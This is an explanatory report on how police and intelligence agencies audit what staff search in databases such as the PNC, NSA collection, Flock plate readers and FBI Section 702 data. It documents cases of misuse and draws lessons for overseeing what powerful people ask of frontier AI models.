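# Auditing what privileged users ask of powerful systems: lessons from police and intelligence databases for frontier AI

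## What is a query audit, and who counts as a privileged user?

A query audit is a review of what people have asked of a sensitive or powerful system. A query is any request a person makes to the system, such as a database search or a prompt to an AI model. The system records each query in an audit log, including who asked for what, when, from where, for what stated reason and with what result. A reviewer later reads some of these entries and judges whether the queries followed the rules. Police forces and intelligence agencies audit the use of their databases this way. These databases hold criminal records, home addresses and, in intelligence work, private communications, but many staff have to search them quickly, so agencies tend to let staff search first and hold them accountable later.

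The method depends entirely on the log. Boleman (2005) wrote in *PNC Transaction Monitoring Policy*, a policy for the English police force Hertfordshire Constabulary, that the security of the Police National Computer (PNC) "depends upon the ability to retrospectively account ...". British officers use the PNC to look up people and vehicles, and enough paperwork about its audits is public to follow a single search through the audit process.

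### One search, from login to review

Around 2011 West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, ran some 700,000 queries a month on the Police National Computer (PNC). Its training slides from that time show how a query worked. An officer who wanted a check could run it or ask a colleague to. Whoever ran it, known as the operator, used a personal PNC user ID. The operator typed the staff number of the person who wanted the search, a space and the reason on what the force called the originator line, and also entered a reason code and the search term. The operator then read the result or passed it on. One sample entry, timed at 11:00:55 on 27 April 2011, has the search term "RIPPER/J", reason code 6 and an explanation that the search was to clean up a bad date of birth.

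Software named Lynx Auditor then checked that both the operator and the requester were on its register, and selected some queries at random for audit. When it selected one, a form appeared on the operator's screen, and the operator had to complete or defer it before carrying on. On the form, operators stated whether they had requested the search or dealt with the person or vehicle, whether they were on duty, and, in their own words, the reason for the search. They could add a crime or custody number in support. If someone else had requested the search, that person got the form by email. A sergeant or other supervisor validated the answers, and an inspector or line manager rechecked a sample. Queries could still be audited if the operator cancelled them.

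Most of the aborted audits failed because operators left out the space after the staff number, so the search was not linked to the person who requested it. One sample record from October 2011 lists the requester as not known, and the follow-up four days later ended in "words of advice".

Hertfordshire Constabulary did the same job on paper. Under its *PNC Transaction Monitoring Procedure*, an auditor picked at least five queries a day, looked for matching records in the force's other systems, and wrote to the requester. The requester had 14 days to return a form with evidence, such as a notebook entry or the number of a penalty notice, and a line manager's signature. A requester who didn't reply got a reminder through their manager and another 14 days. After that, the auditor could put them on a list for closer monitoring and refer them to the professional standards department, which handles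 misconduct. The auditor could also refer suspected misuse at any time. The form had a box for "I did not carry out/request this PNC transaction", which could help the force notice that somebody had searched in a colleague's name.

A good log entry lets a stranger reconstruct all of this months later. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024), which binds the American agencies that use the bureau's criminal justice databases, requires each entry to establish what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved. For searches of the national criminal-history index the log must also name the operator, the requester, the agency entitled to the answer and anyone who received it second-hand. Version 6.1 replaced that edition in June 2026, and the summary of changes in the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin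 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists none to these fields. Together with the British forms, the policy yields a working list:

| Field | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Operator | Tie the query to an account and a person |
| Requester | Find who wanted the answer, if someone else typed |
| Date and time | Compare the query with shifts and incidents |
| Device and place | Spot a search from an odd terminal or location |
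| Search term | See whose record the operator was after |
| Stated reason and case number | Test the explanation against other records |
| Result | Learn whether the search succeeded and what came back |
| Recipients | Follow the information after it left the screen |

### Why a login is not enough

Access control means the rules and software that determine which accounts may open which records. It keeps out strangers and can keep a payroll clerk out of the criminal files, but it cannot detect why someone with access runs a search. A detective could use the same account to look up the same licence plate for a burglary case or to find a former partner.

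The typical abuser is therefore someone authorised to log in. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used a valid login to run a plate search for money, breaking his department's rule on the purposes of searches, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*. The court overturned his conviction under the federal computer-fraud law by six votes to three, SCOTUSblog reported, rejecting the government's view that an improper reason turns permitted access into a federal computer crime. The College of Policing's *Accountability, compliance and malpractice* (2023), which is guidance for British forces, separates user audit, which monitors what staff do with their access, from cyber security audit, which checks for interference from outside.

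### Four controls on purpose

Pre-approval requires a second person's consent before a query runs. It is the only one of the four main controls that can prevent a bad search outright. It suits rare and intrusive queries but is hard to apply at high volume. West Midlands runs 700,000 queries a month, or about 16 a minute, day and night. Spending one minute on each approval would take nearly 11,700 hours a month, the working time of roughly 70 full-time staff, and officers at the roadside would have to wait. Approvers with that workload start to approve queries without thinking. Pre-approval also fails when the approver is complicit in the abuse or works for the person asking.

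Written justification makes the searcher record a reason. Parliament has removed this duty for British police, as the ICO explains in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, and the change took effect on 20 August 2025, according to the law firm Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The government had argued in its *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) that people who misuse data are "highly unlikely to admit to this in a formal log", and estimated that dropping the requirement would save up to 1.5 million hours of police time a year. Forces must still log the date and time of each look-up and, so far as possible, who made it, according to the ICO's *What is logging?*. Article 25 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, in Chapter IV, *Controller and processor*, requires logs that also let a reviewer establish the justification.

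In *Police to get more data powers despite Sarah Everard records breach*, Open Rights Group objected that abuses could go undetected without recorded reasons. Someone can test a false reason, so recording reasons is useful even though the government is surely right that a corrupt officer will not type the truth. For example, an officer who writes that he stopped a car on a certain street at nine in the evening should have been on shift and should have a notebook entry. If nobody records a reason at the time, the officer can make up one that fits the evidence after the auditor contacts him. The FBI policy falls between the British and European positions. Users enter purpose codes, and must give a reason for a criminal-history search if a system manager or agency administrator asks for one. The factsheet's case against recording reasons is strongest where nobody checks them, because unchecked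 reasons are close to useless.

Later review is the query audit itself. Agencies rely on it because it puts almost no burden on the honest searcher. It can also detect patterns that no single approval would reveal, such as one officer's repeated searches for one address. The ICO, as regulator, notes in *What are the security considerations for logging?* that knowing somebody reads the logs can deter staff from misuse. But review cannot take the information back. By the time the deadline in a Hertfordshire auditor's first letter passed, the searcher had held the answer for at least two weeks.

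An audit also depends on how much of the log someone reads. Checking five queries a day would cover about one in 4,700 at West Midlands' volume, though the national audit manual that Hertfordshire followed called for samples in proportion to traffic. The FBI requires logs to be reviewed weekly. North Yorkshire Police's *Police National Database Access Control Procedure* provides for monthly audits of a separate intelligence-sharing database. The College of Policing acknowledges that practice varies across British forces and that the number of trained auditors "may have dwindled". The FBI requires logs to be kept for at least one year, so the relevant log may no longer exist if a complaint arrives in the second year.

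The last control is telling the person whose records were searched. That person often knows something no auditor does, such as that the officer who looked her up is her former husband, so notice can expose a search that looks routine on paper. But notice comes after the harm, and it would warn suspects during an investigation, so police and intelligence agencies could use it only with delays and wide exceptions. Neither the Hertfordshire nor the West Midlands procedure provides for notice. The College of Policing tells people who suspect misuse of their data to complain to the force, which assumes they have some way of finding out.

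### Three kinds of privileged user

All four controls depend on someone being able to refuse or punish the searcher, and how likely that is depends on who is searching. A privileged user is anyone with unusual power over a system. Computer security specialists often use the term more narrowly. The FBI policy, for example, reserves it for people who may perform security functions that general users may not. That definition covers the engineer who manages accounts, but not a detective with a search account or the chief who gives orders to both.

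Authorised searchers are the detectives, analysts and dispatchers who query the database as part of their work. Their power comes from what they can look up, and they normally control neither the log nor the people who read it. Ordinary query audit works well for them. A supervisor can demand an explanation, the auditor can compare it with other records, and the professional standards department can then take over the case. This process is weak when a supervisor signs whatever arrives, which is presumably why both British forces added another check after the first signature.

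Administrators are the technical staff who can change accounts, settings and sometimes the logs themselves. Reviewing a log weekly offers little protection against someone who can edit it before the review. The FBI policy states that people with privileged access who are themselves under audit may block the audit or alter its records. It therefore separates the power to manage logging from other technical powers, limits that power to a small group, and requires a record of every attempt to open, change or destroy the log file. However, system and network administrators remain on the policy's list of people who may manage the logging. A stronger safeguard is to have a separate custodian keep the log in a tamper-evident form, so that any later changes show.

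Top decision-makers may never run a query themselves, but they can order queries and can also appoint, instruct or dismiss the people who review them. One training example in the FBI policy describes a county sheriff's office where dispatchers run searches at the request of the sheriff and deputies. If the sheriff requests a search and the dispatcher fills in the requester field honestly, the log will show the sheriff's name, but someone must still be able to question the sheriff about it. In West Midlands, the audit went from the operator to the supervisor and then to the inspector, and an audit that works this way has no one to review the person at the top. Even a perfect log does not help if its only readers owe their jobs to the person named in it. The safeguard has to be a reviewer whom that person cannot easily remove, and who has a right to see the logs and can report to someone else.

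The US federal government has a watchdog built partly on those lines, the inspector general, who works inside a government body. Federal law, as published by GovInfo, gives the office the purpose of keeping both the head of that body and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems. Legislators regarded independence as essential, yet inspectors general sit within the agencies they examine, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The president can remove some of them. Others answer more directly to the person they watch, since the agency head both appoints and removes them. In either case, Congress must receive detailed, case-specific reasons in writing at least 30 days before a removal, which gives it time to object (Congressional Research Service, 2025). US senators Grassley and Durbin wrote to President Trump that Congress had received neither the notice nor the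 reasons before the reported firing of inspectors general from 18 offices, and asked him to supply the information immediately.

Frontier models raise the same question about people at the top. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a few companies build them. A chief executive or senior official with wide access to such a model could use it to sift surveillance data, plan a campaign against opponents or prepare a cyber operation. This work used to need analysts, lawyers and engineers, any of whom might refuse the order or report it. A leader whose model complies needs fewer of these people, perhaps none. Models refuse some requests, but the head of the company that builds one may be able to have its limits changed. The audit log might then be the only record of what the leader asked for, and the leader might control it too.

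## How have police and intelligence staff misused the databases they were trusted with?

In most of the misuse on record, authorised users look up people from their private lives, such as girlfriends, husbands, exes and the exes' new partners. Some look up celebrities or colleagues out of curiosity, and a smaller number sell what they find or use it against critics. The evidence comes from an inspector general, a state auditor, the courts and a good deal of journalism. These sources counted different things, so their totals are hard to compare.

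### Twelve cases at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications for the US government. Its analysts can search what it has collected, and they can "task" a phone number, which makes the system start collecting that number's calls. In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked how often staff had deliberately misused these powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied that it knew of 12 substantiated instances since the start of 2003. It also had two open investigations and was reviewing another allegation.

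In one case, a civilian employee posted abroad put nine foreign women's phone numbers under surveillance between about 1998 and 2003 and listened to the calls. He also traced the contacts of one number, put their numbers under surveillance too, and twice incidentally collected an American's communications. The inspector general learned of him only because a woman he was sleeping with, herself a US government employee, suspected that he was listening to her calls and told a colleague. He resigned before anyone proposed a punishment.

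Another employee found a foreign number in her husband's mobile phone, suspected an affair and targeted the number for surveillance, so the system recorded her husband. She reported herself to NSA security in 2004 and resigned before the agency could dismiss her. In a third case, a member of the military used his first day with access to search for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, an American. A review of the audit logs found the searches four days later. He said that he had wanted to practise on the system and had received nothing back. He was demoted one grade and lost half his pay for two months.

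| How the case came to light | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own account, sometimes in a polygraph test | 5 | Two retired and two resigned before discipline; one got a reprimand and a 10-day suspension |
| Review of audit logs | 4 | Two military members lost rank and pay, a third lost his access, and a civilian got a written reprimand |
| Report from the NSA's compliance office | 1 | Resigned before the agency could dismiss him |
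| Colleague's report | 1 | Resigned before discipline |
| Found by the employee's agency, method not given | 1 | Resigned before discipline |

The four people caught by log review all received some penalty, while seven of the other eight left before they could be penalized. This is partly because three of the four were in the military, which can punish members even if they want to leave. The letter mentions six referrals to the Justice Department and one decision not to prosecute. The Center for Public Integrity found no sign that any of the 12 faced criminal penalties.

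Log review seems to have improved over the decade. The letter doesn't credit log review with finding any of the five cases it dates before 2005, but log review found four of the six cases the letter dates to 2005 or later. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because misuse that only a confession would reveal can take years to surface. One man disclosed in 2011, before a routine polygraph, that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004.

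### Police records and driver's licences

American police databases have many more users than the NSA's, and there is no central record of their misuse. For its 2016 investigation *Across US, Police Officers Abuse Confidential Databases*, the Associated Press requested disciplinary records from all 50 states and about three dozen large police departments. It counted more than 325 instances from 2013 to 2015 in which officers or other staff resigned or were fired or suspended over database misuse. It also found more than 250 instances of reprimands, counselling or other light discipline, and more than 90 in which the type of discipline was unspecified.

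The reporters called their tally an undercount. Some departments sent nothing, and some states refused or kept no usable records. Florida reported about 400 violations of its driver database in two years but did not describe the allegations or the punishments. The reporters tried to leave out harmless cases, such as new staff who ran their own names in training, but some probably stayed in because the records were patchy.

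A state auditor with access to the logs could examine the searches more directly. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013) covered a state website that holds driver's licence data, including photographs. In fiscal year 2012, more than 11,000 law enforcement staff used the site and ran about 3.8 million queries. The state's investigation files showed that 88 of these users, or about 0.8 percent, had misused it.

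The auditor then looked for odd patterns in the log. More than half of the users had searched for people with their own name or surname, or had searched disproportionately for people of one sex. Neither figure measures misuse. The 88 were people somebody had already thought worth investigating. The pattern test would flag an officer called Johnson who stopped other Johnsons, but would miss an officer who looked up a neighbour. According to minutes of the Minnesota Legislature (2013), it had not been determined whether the questionable queries were work or misuse.

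The two agencies that held the logs had done little to monitor them. According to an April 2014 update to *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases*, one had since begun random audits, and the other had installed a tool that searches for unusual patterns. Officers could no longer open the data from just any computer with an internet connection, and they had to state a purpose before viewing a photograph.

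In 2013, a state agency wrote to tell Amy Krekelberg, a Minneapolis police officer, that one of its employees had looked up thousands of people, including her. She used a right under Minnesota law to ask who else had opened her record, and only then learned how often people had searched for her. Her lawsuit alleged that staff of 40 organizations had looked her up nearly 1,000 times between 2003 and 2013, the Star Tribune reported.

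The trial dealt with a narrower group, 58 Minneapolis officers whom her lawyers accused of looking her up without a lawful purpose. Human Rights Watch (2019) puts the number of searches at 74, and MPR News' *Jury awards $585K to Minnesota officer over license lookups* (2019) puts it at 87. The jury awarded her $585,000, but an appeals court ordered a new trial in March 2021 (Lamoureux, *Eighth Circuit Orders New Trial for Unauthorized Data Access*), and the city settled for $315,000. The case is better evidence of how many people may open one colleague's record than of how many of them broke the law.

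Open Rights Group cited a similar breach in Britain involving records about Sarah Everard, whom a serving Metropolitan Police officer murdered in 2021.

### Licence plate readers

Roadside licence plate readers photograph passing cars and store the plate, time and place in a database that police can search, usually without a warrant. A search can show where someone has been all week, which reveals more than the address in a driver's licence record. Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, says it has more than 120,000 cameras and 140,000 active users, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Using police and court records, the newspaper found at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of unauthorised use or charged over it. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officer was spying on a partner, an ex, an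 ex's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) is a longer list, with about 90 entries, the latest from November 2026. The Institute, a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, compiles the list from media reports and public records. Many of the entries are allegations that no court has tested.

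In one case, investigators say Asad Zahir, a patrol officer in Shively, Kentucky, used the Flock camera system to search for two vehicles registered to his former girlfriend, the mother of his child. They say he ran 2,048 searches between January and May 2026, an average of more than a dozen a day. He ran 241 of them while she had a protection order against him, according to KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system*. He gave a drug investigation as the reason, but police say no such investigation involved her. WDRB (2026) reported that prosecutors charged him with official misconduct and unlawful access to a computer, and that a judge entered a not guilty plea on his behalf.

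The log held all those searches for more than three months before anyone acted on them. Flock had introduced an automatic checking tool in April, and about one agency in four had switched it on by early August. On a Monday in late August, Shively switched it on too. The tool immediately flagged the searches, and police arrested Zahir the next day.

In Mooresville, North Carolina, police charged officer Elizabeth Snowman with illegally accessing computers. She had made 31 searches. Police say she tracked her boyfriend's ex-wife, at least twice while off duty, and mostly gave motor vehicle infractions as her reason, according to ABC News' *Officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026). Investigators say she denied any personal use when they questioned her, according to FOX 29's *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's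 ex-wife* (2026).

Mooresville audits its Flock searches every month, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Mooresville officer accused of using Flock cameras to spy on boyfriend's ex-wife*, and that may be why the number stayed at 31. WCCB Charlotte's *Mooresville PD* reported that a wider audit there found several policy breaches but no further criminal misuse. The Shively case shows that a log achieves little when nobody reads it, but two cases can't prove that monthly audits keep misuse small.

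### What the searchers wanted

Personal motives are the most common in every collection of cases. Eight of the 12 people in the NSA letter targeted a spouse, a lover or a former partner. The Associated Press found similar motives among police, along with quarrels over money and property. A Phoenix officer searched for a neighbour during a long dispute. An Ohio officer looked up a friend's landlord and showed up in the middle of the night to demand money he said the landlord owed her. He pleaded guilty, but told the reporters he had made the search as a safety precaution.

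Searches made out of curiosity usually do less damage, though they can involve many more people. A Miami-Dade officer admitted to looking up dozens of officers and celebrities, including the basketball player LeBron James. One of Krekelberg's lawyers attributed the searches for her to personal curiosity. A military analyst at the NSA searched a country's phone numbers to help him learn its language.

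Fewer cases involve money. A retired New York sergeant received probation for selling criminal records to a private investigator. The former Georgia officer in the Van Buren case faced a charge of taking a bribe to find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. In Charlotte, prosecutors have charged an officer with illegally accessing government computers, allegedly to get licence plate data for a drug dealer (Markham 2026, *News Roundup*). The reward can also be something other than cash, as when a Phoenix officer gave a woman details about stolen cars in return for arranging sexual encounters for him.

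Politically motivated searches are the hardest misuse to prove, because a police force can nearly always suggest a proper reason for looking up a public figure, and few people can disprove it years later. Miami-Dade's police department did punish two officers for running checks on a journalist who had aired unflattering stories about it. Deb Roschen, a former county commissioner in Minnesota, alleged that officials had searched for her and other politicians over ten years because she had questioned county spending and the sheriff's programmes, but an appeals court rejected her suit because the plaintiffs had not shown that the searches were impermissible.

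Some misuse has no private motive. The Minnesota auditor found staff using a police incident database for gun permit checks and some job applications, which the law did not allow. An NSA analyst studying a legitimate target then searched for information about the target's relative in the United States. These people were doing their jobs, or thought they were, so an auditor who looks only for searches about ex-partners would miss them.

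### How the cases came out, and what followed

Personal cases may be so common among known cases partly because they are easier to discover. A stalker often wants his target to know he is watching. In Kansas a police lieutenant texted his ex-wife demanding to know where she had taken their children, and later described the restaurant where she had celebrated her birthday. People who buy records keep quiet, and the person whose record is sold may never suspect a search. Searches made for money or political purposes are therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest.

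The Institute for Justice writes that most of its cases came to light when victims went to the police, and only a few through internal investigations, but most of its entries do not state how the case began. Of the rest, six are attributed to an audit, five to journalists, and about as many to a victim's complaint or her own search of published logs. Many of the audit cases date from 2026, after Flock introduced its checking tool. Flock says one department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches.

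Journalists and victims could search the logs only because some agencies had released them under public records laws. The website Have I Been Flocked compiles these logs and lets people look up their own plate number. Two people in Milwaukee used it and found that an officer had searched for their cars nearly 180 times in two months. Prosecutors later charged him with misconduct. Internal reviewers are not always reliable. A Milwaukee detective who was investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock now faces charges himself, with a criminal complaint accusing him of using the system to follow someone. Neither he nor his lawyer responded to The Washington Post.

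Punishment varies widely, even for similar conduct. CBS News reported that Minnesota suspended 28 of the 88 proven misusers and sent letters to 44, while their own agencies fired two. Denver's independent monitor reviewed 25 officers punished over ten years and found that most had received no more than a reprimand. Punishment looks much harsher in the licence plate cases, where nearly all the officers on the Institute for Justice list lost their jobs and faced criminal charges. But the institute relies largely on news reports, which are more likely to cover an arrest than a reprimand.

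The Kansas lieutenant pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months of probation. A lieutenant in Fort Bend County, Texas, used Flock to monitor several people dozens of times, including a relative he was in conflict with, and received a two-day suspension. Some of the difference is due to state law. The Washington Post counted at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime. In Idaho, where it is not a crime in itself, a former sheriff faced no charges for repeatedly searching for his wife's car. He said he was testing the system's reliability.

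### Why the counts do not give a rate

Dividing these cases by the number of users doesn't give the rate of misuse, because a case is counted only if someone notices the misuse, an agency confirms it and the result becomes public. Twelve proven cases could mean 12 abusers at an agency that catches everyone, or 1,200 at an agency that catches one in a hundred. The Center for Public Integrity made this point about the NSA letter, whose small total could reflect either disciplined staff or poor auditing.

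People on both sides of the Flock debate still draw conclusions from such totals. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of American officers. Flock was involved in 46 of The Washington Post's 50 cases, or about one for every 3,000 of its active users. That ratio covers only users who have been caught and accused, so the share who have misused the system could be far higher. A reporter at the Institute for Justice called the known cases the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that many remain hidden, but nobody can tell from the list how many.

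The Institute for Justice's count of romantic stalking cases rose from 18 in late April 2026 to 47 by late August and about 90 by November. Some entries date back to 2021, so part of the growth comes from old misuse that investigators and journalists have only recently found. Officers may also be abusing the cameras more as the network expands, but the tally can't show how much each cause contributes.

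Counts also depend on where the authorities look. Jarrett's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (2026) reports that 57 of the 170 incidents in a broader Institute for Justice database were in Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the country's population. Georgia also has a specific law against misusing plate readers and a state bureau that investigates such cases and announces the arrests. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Conyers Police Department Employee* (2026) describes a case in which a police department asked for help on 21 July after an internal audit, and agents arrested a dispatch supervisor the next day. A state without such a law or bureau could have just as much misuse and report almost none of it.

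Definitions change the totals as well. The NSA letter covers only intentional misuse that investigators had substantiated. The national security blog emptywheel, in *Half the LOVEINT Violations Committed by Non-NSA Employees* (2013), argued that this left out most knowing violations, because the agency's internal reports classed about 9 percent of all violations as breaches of rules the analyst knew. By contrast, the 279 incidents in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) include both staff misuse and camera errors that led police to stop innocent drivers. Even a count limited to staff misuse obscures differences in scale, since an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who allegedly made more than 10,000 searches and a Little Rock officer who made 28 are each one entry.

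Many log entries contain too little information to judge whether a search was proper, even if someone read every one. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons entered, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" as the reason without anyone noticing.

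## What did a decade of auditing the FBI's searches show?

Audits of the FBI's searches of foreign intelligence data found tens of thousands of violations. Violations fell sharply after the bureau changed its search software and made staff get approval before searching. But the audits missed one kind of search for about ten years because the system never logged it. Few query audits have such a full public record, so these are some of the best evidence of what audits can achieve when reviewers take them seriously.

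### What Section 702 allows and who reviews the searches

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008. It lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence target foreigners abroad and compel American communications companies to help collect their messages, without a court order for each target. The government may not target Americans this way, but if an American writes to a foreign target, the government collects that exchange too.

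The FBI receives raw material only from targets relevant to its own national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 percent of the total in 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board is an independent federal watchdog, but its staff wrote this report and its members have not voted on it.

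A U.S. person query searches this material with a term that identifies an American, such as a name or phone number. The search collects nothing new, but it lets an FBI employee find and read an American's messages without a warrant.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes the three-part standard that every query must meet. The searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must word the search so that it doesn't pull in unnecessary material. If an agent finds an American's phone number among a foreign spy's contacts, that link could justify a search for the number. An agent who searched for everyone in the American's office, just in case, would have no facts to support most of those searches. Even a typing error violates the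 standard, because the agent has no facts to support a search for the wrong number.

FBI lawyers now approve U.S. person queries before they run. The bureau's internal auditors review the logs each week, as do lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI. The division's lawyers can't open the search systems, so they work from logs the FBI sends them and email the searcher or a local FBI lawyer when an entry is unclear.

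The division must report every violation it finds to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). The FISC reviews the FBI's search rules each year, with advice from outside experts, and can demand changes. Congress receives regular reports on violations and has to reconsider Section 702 every few years because it gives the law an expiry date.

### Rising violations and the 2018 ruling

The division's audits found no significant problems in the first years. From about 2016 they found more and more improper searches, many by staff who had misunderstood the standard. Some staff vetted people by searching for anything damaging the FBI held on them, without facts linking each person to foreign intelligence.

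Batch searches multiplied these errors because an employee could run a long list of names or numbers under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff, one improper term makes the whole batch noncompliant, so a list of 50 phone numbers with two improper entries counts as 50 violations. The totals from those years therefore overstate how many individual searches lacked a basis.

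In October 2018 the FISC ruled that the FBI's search rules, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with both Section 702 and the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The court found that the FBI and its Justice Department reviewers understood the search standard differently. It also faulted the FBI's records because staff did not have to write down why they searched for an American, as analysts at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center did, so reviewers had little to judge. The court's outside advisers proposed that the FBI require written reasons too, and the court approved of the idea, partly because an employee who has to write a reason is more likely to think about the standard.

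The FBI introduced written justifications in 2019 but let staff choose one from a drop-down menu. The court later doubted that picking a menu item amounted to a statement of facts. The menu had much the same weakness as the one-word reasons in Norfolk's licence plate logs.

### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

The violations continued in 2020 and 2021, and some involved politics. FBI staff ran a batch search on people arrested in connection with the protests and civil unrest of summer 2020. They also searched for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. At the time, the FBI could search the data for foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the searchers in each case lacked specific facts suggesting that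 they would find either.

Unlike the cases of police officers who looked up former partners, these cases show no sign of a private motive in the published accounts. The division attributed many of the FBI's violations to confusion about the rules. But a search of a campaign's donors can do political damage whatever the searcher's motive.

The software caused many other violations. FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the system included Section 702 data unless they opted out. The bureau chose this default so that nobody would miss a threat, but many employees searched the data without knowing it. Staff also mislabelled more than 60,000 searches in 2021. Over 90 percent of that year's labelling errors were U.S. person queries marked as something else, so they could escape the extra safeguards.

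Reviewers usually checked only about 90 days of searches at a selection of field offices, and they reached some smaller offices only once every four years, so the number of known violations is a minimum. In September 2021 the FISC called the problems "substantial and persistent" and said the FBI's reading of the standard was unreasonably lenient.

### Changing the software and requiring approval

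In the summer of 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the employee chose to include it. In June it began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and that autumn it replaced the drop-down menu with a box in which staff had to write out the facts. In March 2022 it added approval rules for sensitive searches, requiring the deputy director to approve any about politicians, candidates, political organisations or journalists, and an FBI lawyer to approve any about religious groups or their leaders.

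Staff had to give a reason in the new text box only when they tried to open the search results, and reviewers found that some had used workarounds to read the results without giving one. In September 2023 the FBI changed the system so that staff had to fill in the box before the search ran. It also extended the requirement for lawyers' approval to batches of any size. In June it had introduced escalating penalties for negligent searches, starting with suspended access and retraining.

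In April 2024 Congress wrote most of these measures into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act and added several more. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every U.S. person query in advance, unless someone's life or safety is at risk. The Justice Department must audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI labels a U.S. person query. The act also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties to preserve or hand over evidence.

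Political appointees may not take part in approving sensitive or batch searches, but the FBI told the inspector general that its director is its only political appointee. The deputy director, who approves searches about politicians and journalists, works directly under the director but formally holds a career post. The rule therefore did not exclude Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025 and had not been a career FBI employee. The inspector general found no breach of the rule, and one witness said Bongino at first appeared to review requests much as his predecessor had.

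Outsiders also can't tell how often the deputy director refuses requests. Bongino's predecessor, Paul Abbate, said he had turned down several, but the FBI keeps records only of those it approves. The inspector general recommended recording refusals too. The FBI objected that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general replied that a spreadsheet would be enough. The objection is weak, because a reviewer who sees only approvals can't tell whether the deputy director screens requests carefully or approves them routinely.

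This gap matters more as the number of sensitive searches grows. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported 227 sensitive searches in 2024 and 839 in 2025. The FBI told them that the increase probably reflected operational need and its employees' better knowledge of the rules, but it had not studied the reasons.

### What the yearly counts measure

The published totals for U.S. person queries fell sharply. Each period runs from December to November, and the figures count each search term once, no matter how many times staff ran it.

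| Year ending in November | U.S. person queries | What affects the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Searches included Section 702 data by default |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One cyber investigation accounted for most of the rise; the default changed in the summer |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year with the new default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Approval for all batches, and reasons before every U.S. person query, began in September |
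| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval for every U.S. person query began in April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI began counting some filter searches that earlier totals left out |

Comparing the 2021 peak with 2024 exaggerates how far ordinary searching fell. Almost all the searches in the first half of 2021 came from a few large batches that one employee ran to find potential American victims of a Russian cyber threat.

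Other published totals were counted differently. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff give half-yearly figures for 2021 that add up to about 3.4 million, which presumably includes repeated searches for the same term. The inspector general used a total of 9,089 for the year from April 2024, which also includes repeats. None of these figures is a count of people, because a "U.S. person" can be a company and one person can have several phone numbers and email addresses.

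The increase in 2025 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. That year the FBI began recording searches made through a filter tool, which it had never counted before. Some of the extra 1,895 queries may be of a kind that staff were already making in 2024, but the published total doesn't separate them.

### Which reforms helped

In October 2025 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier appeared to have stopped. Among the searches the National Security Division reviewed, the share that failed the three-part standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in the year after the new law.

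The division found 127 violations among that year's 9,089 U.S. person queries, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. Sixty-eight of the searches failed the standard itself. Of these, 37 failed only because of a typing error, and 13 failed mostly because the searcher forgot to apply a limit that a lawyer had approved, such as restricting the search to one type of case. Only 18 lacked sufficient facts. Most of the other violations were searches that staff ran without the required approval, and nearly half of those unapproved searches took place in the first two months of the new rule.

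The inspector general credited several reforms but didn't try to measure each one's share, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The change of default had a major effect, since it ended most accidental searches. Lawyers' approval largely solved the problem of improper batch searches. Reviewers had found tens of thousands of them from 2019 to 2021, but found only two that failed the standard after September 2023. The inspector general also gave some credit to written reasons, approval for sensitive and U.S. person queries, training, penalties and the ban on searches made only for evidence of a crime. Since 2023 the FBI has also judged the heads of its field offices partly on whether they hold regular compliance meetings, but the inspector general couldn't tell whether this had any direct effect.

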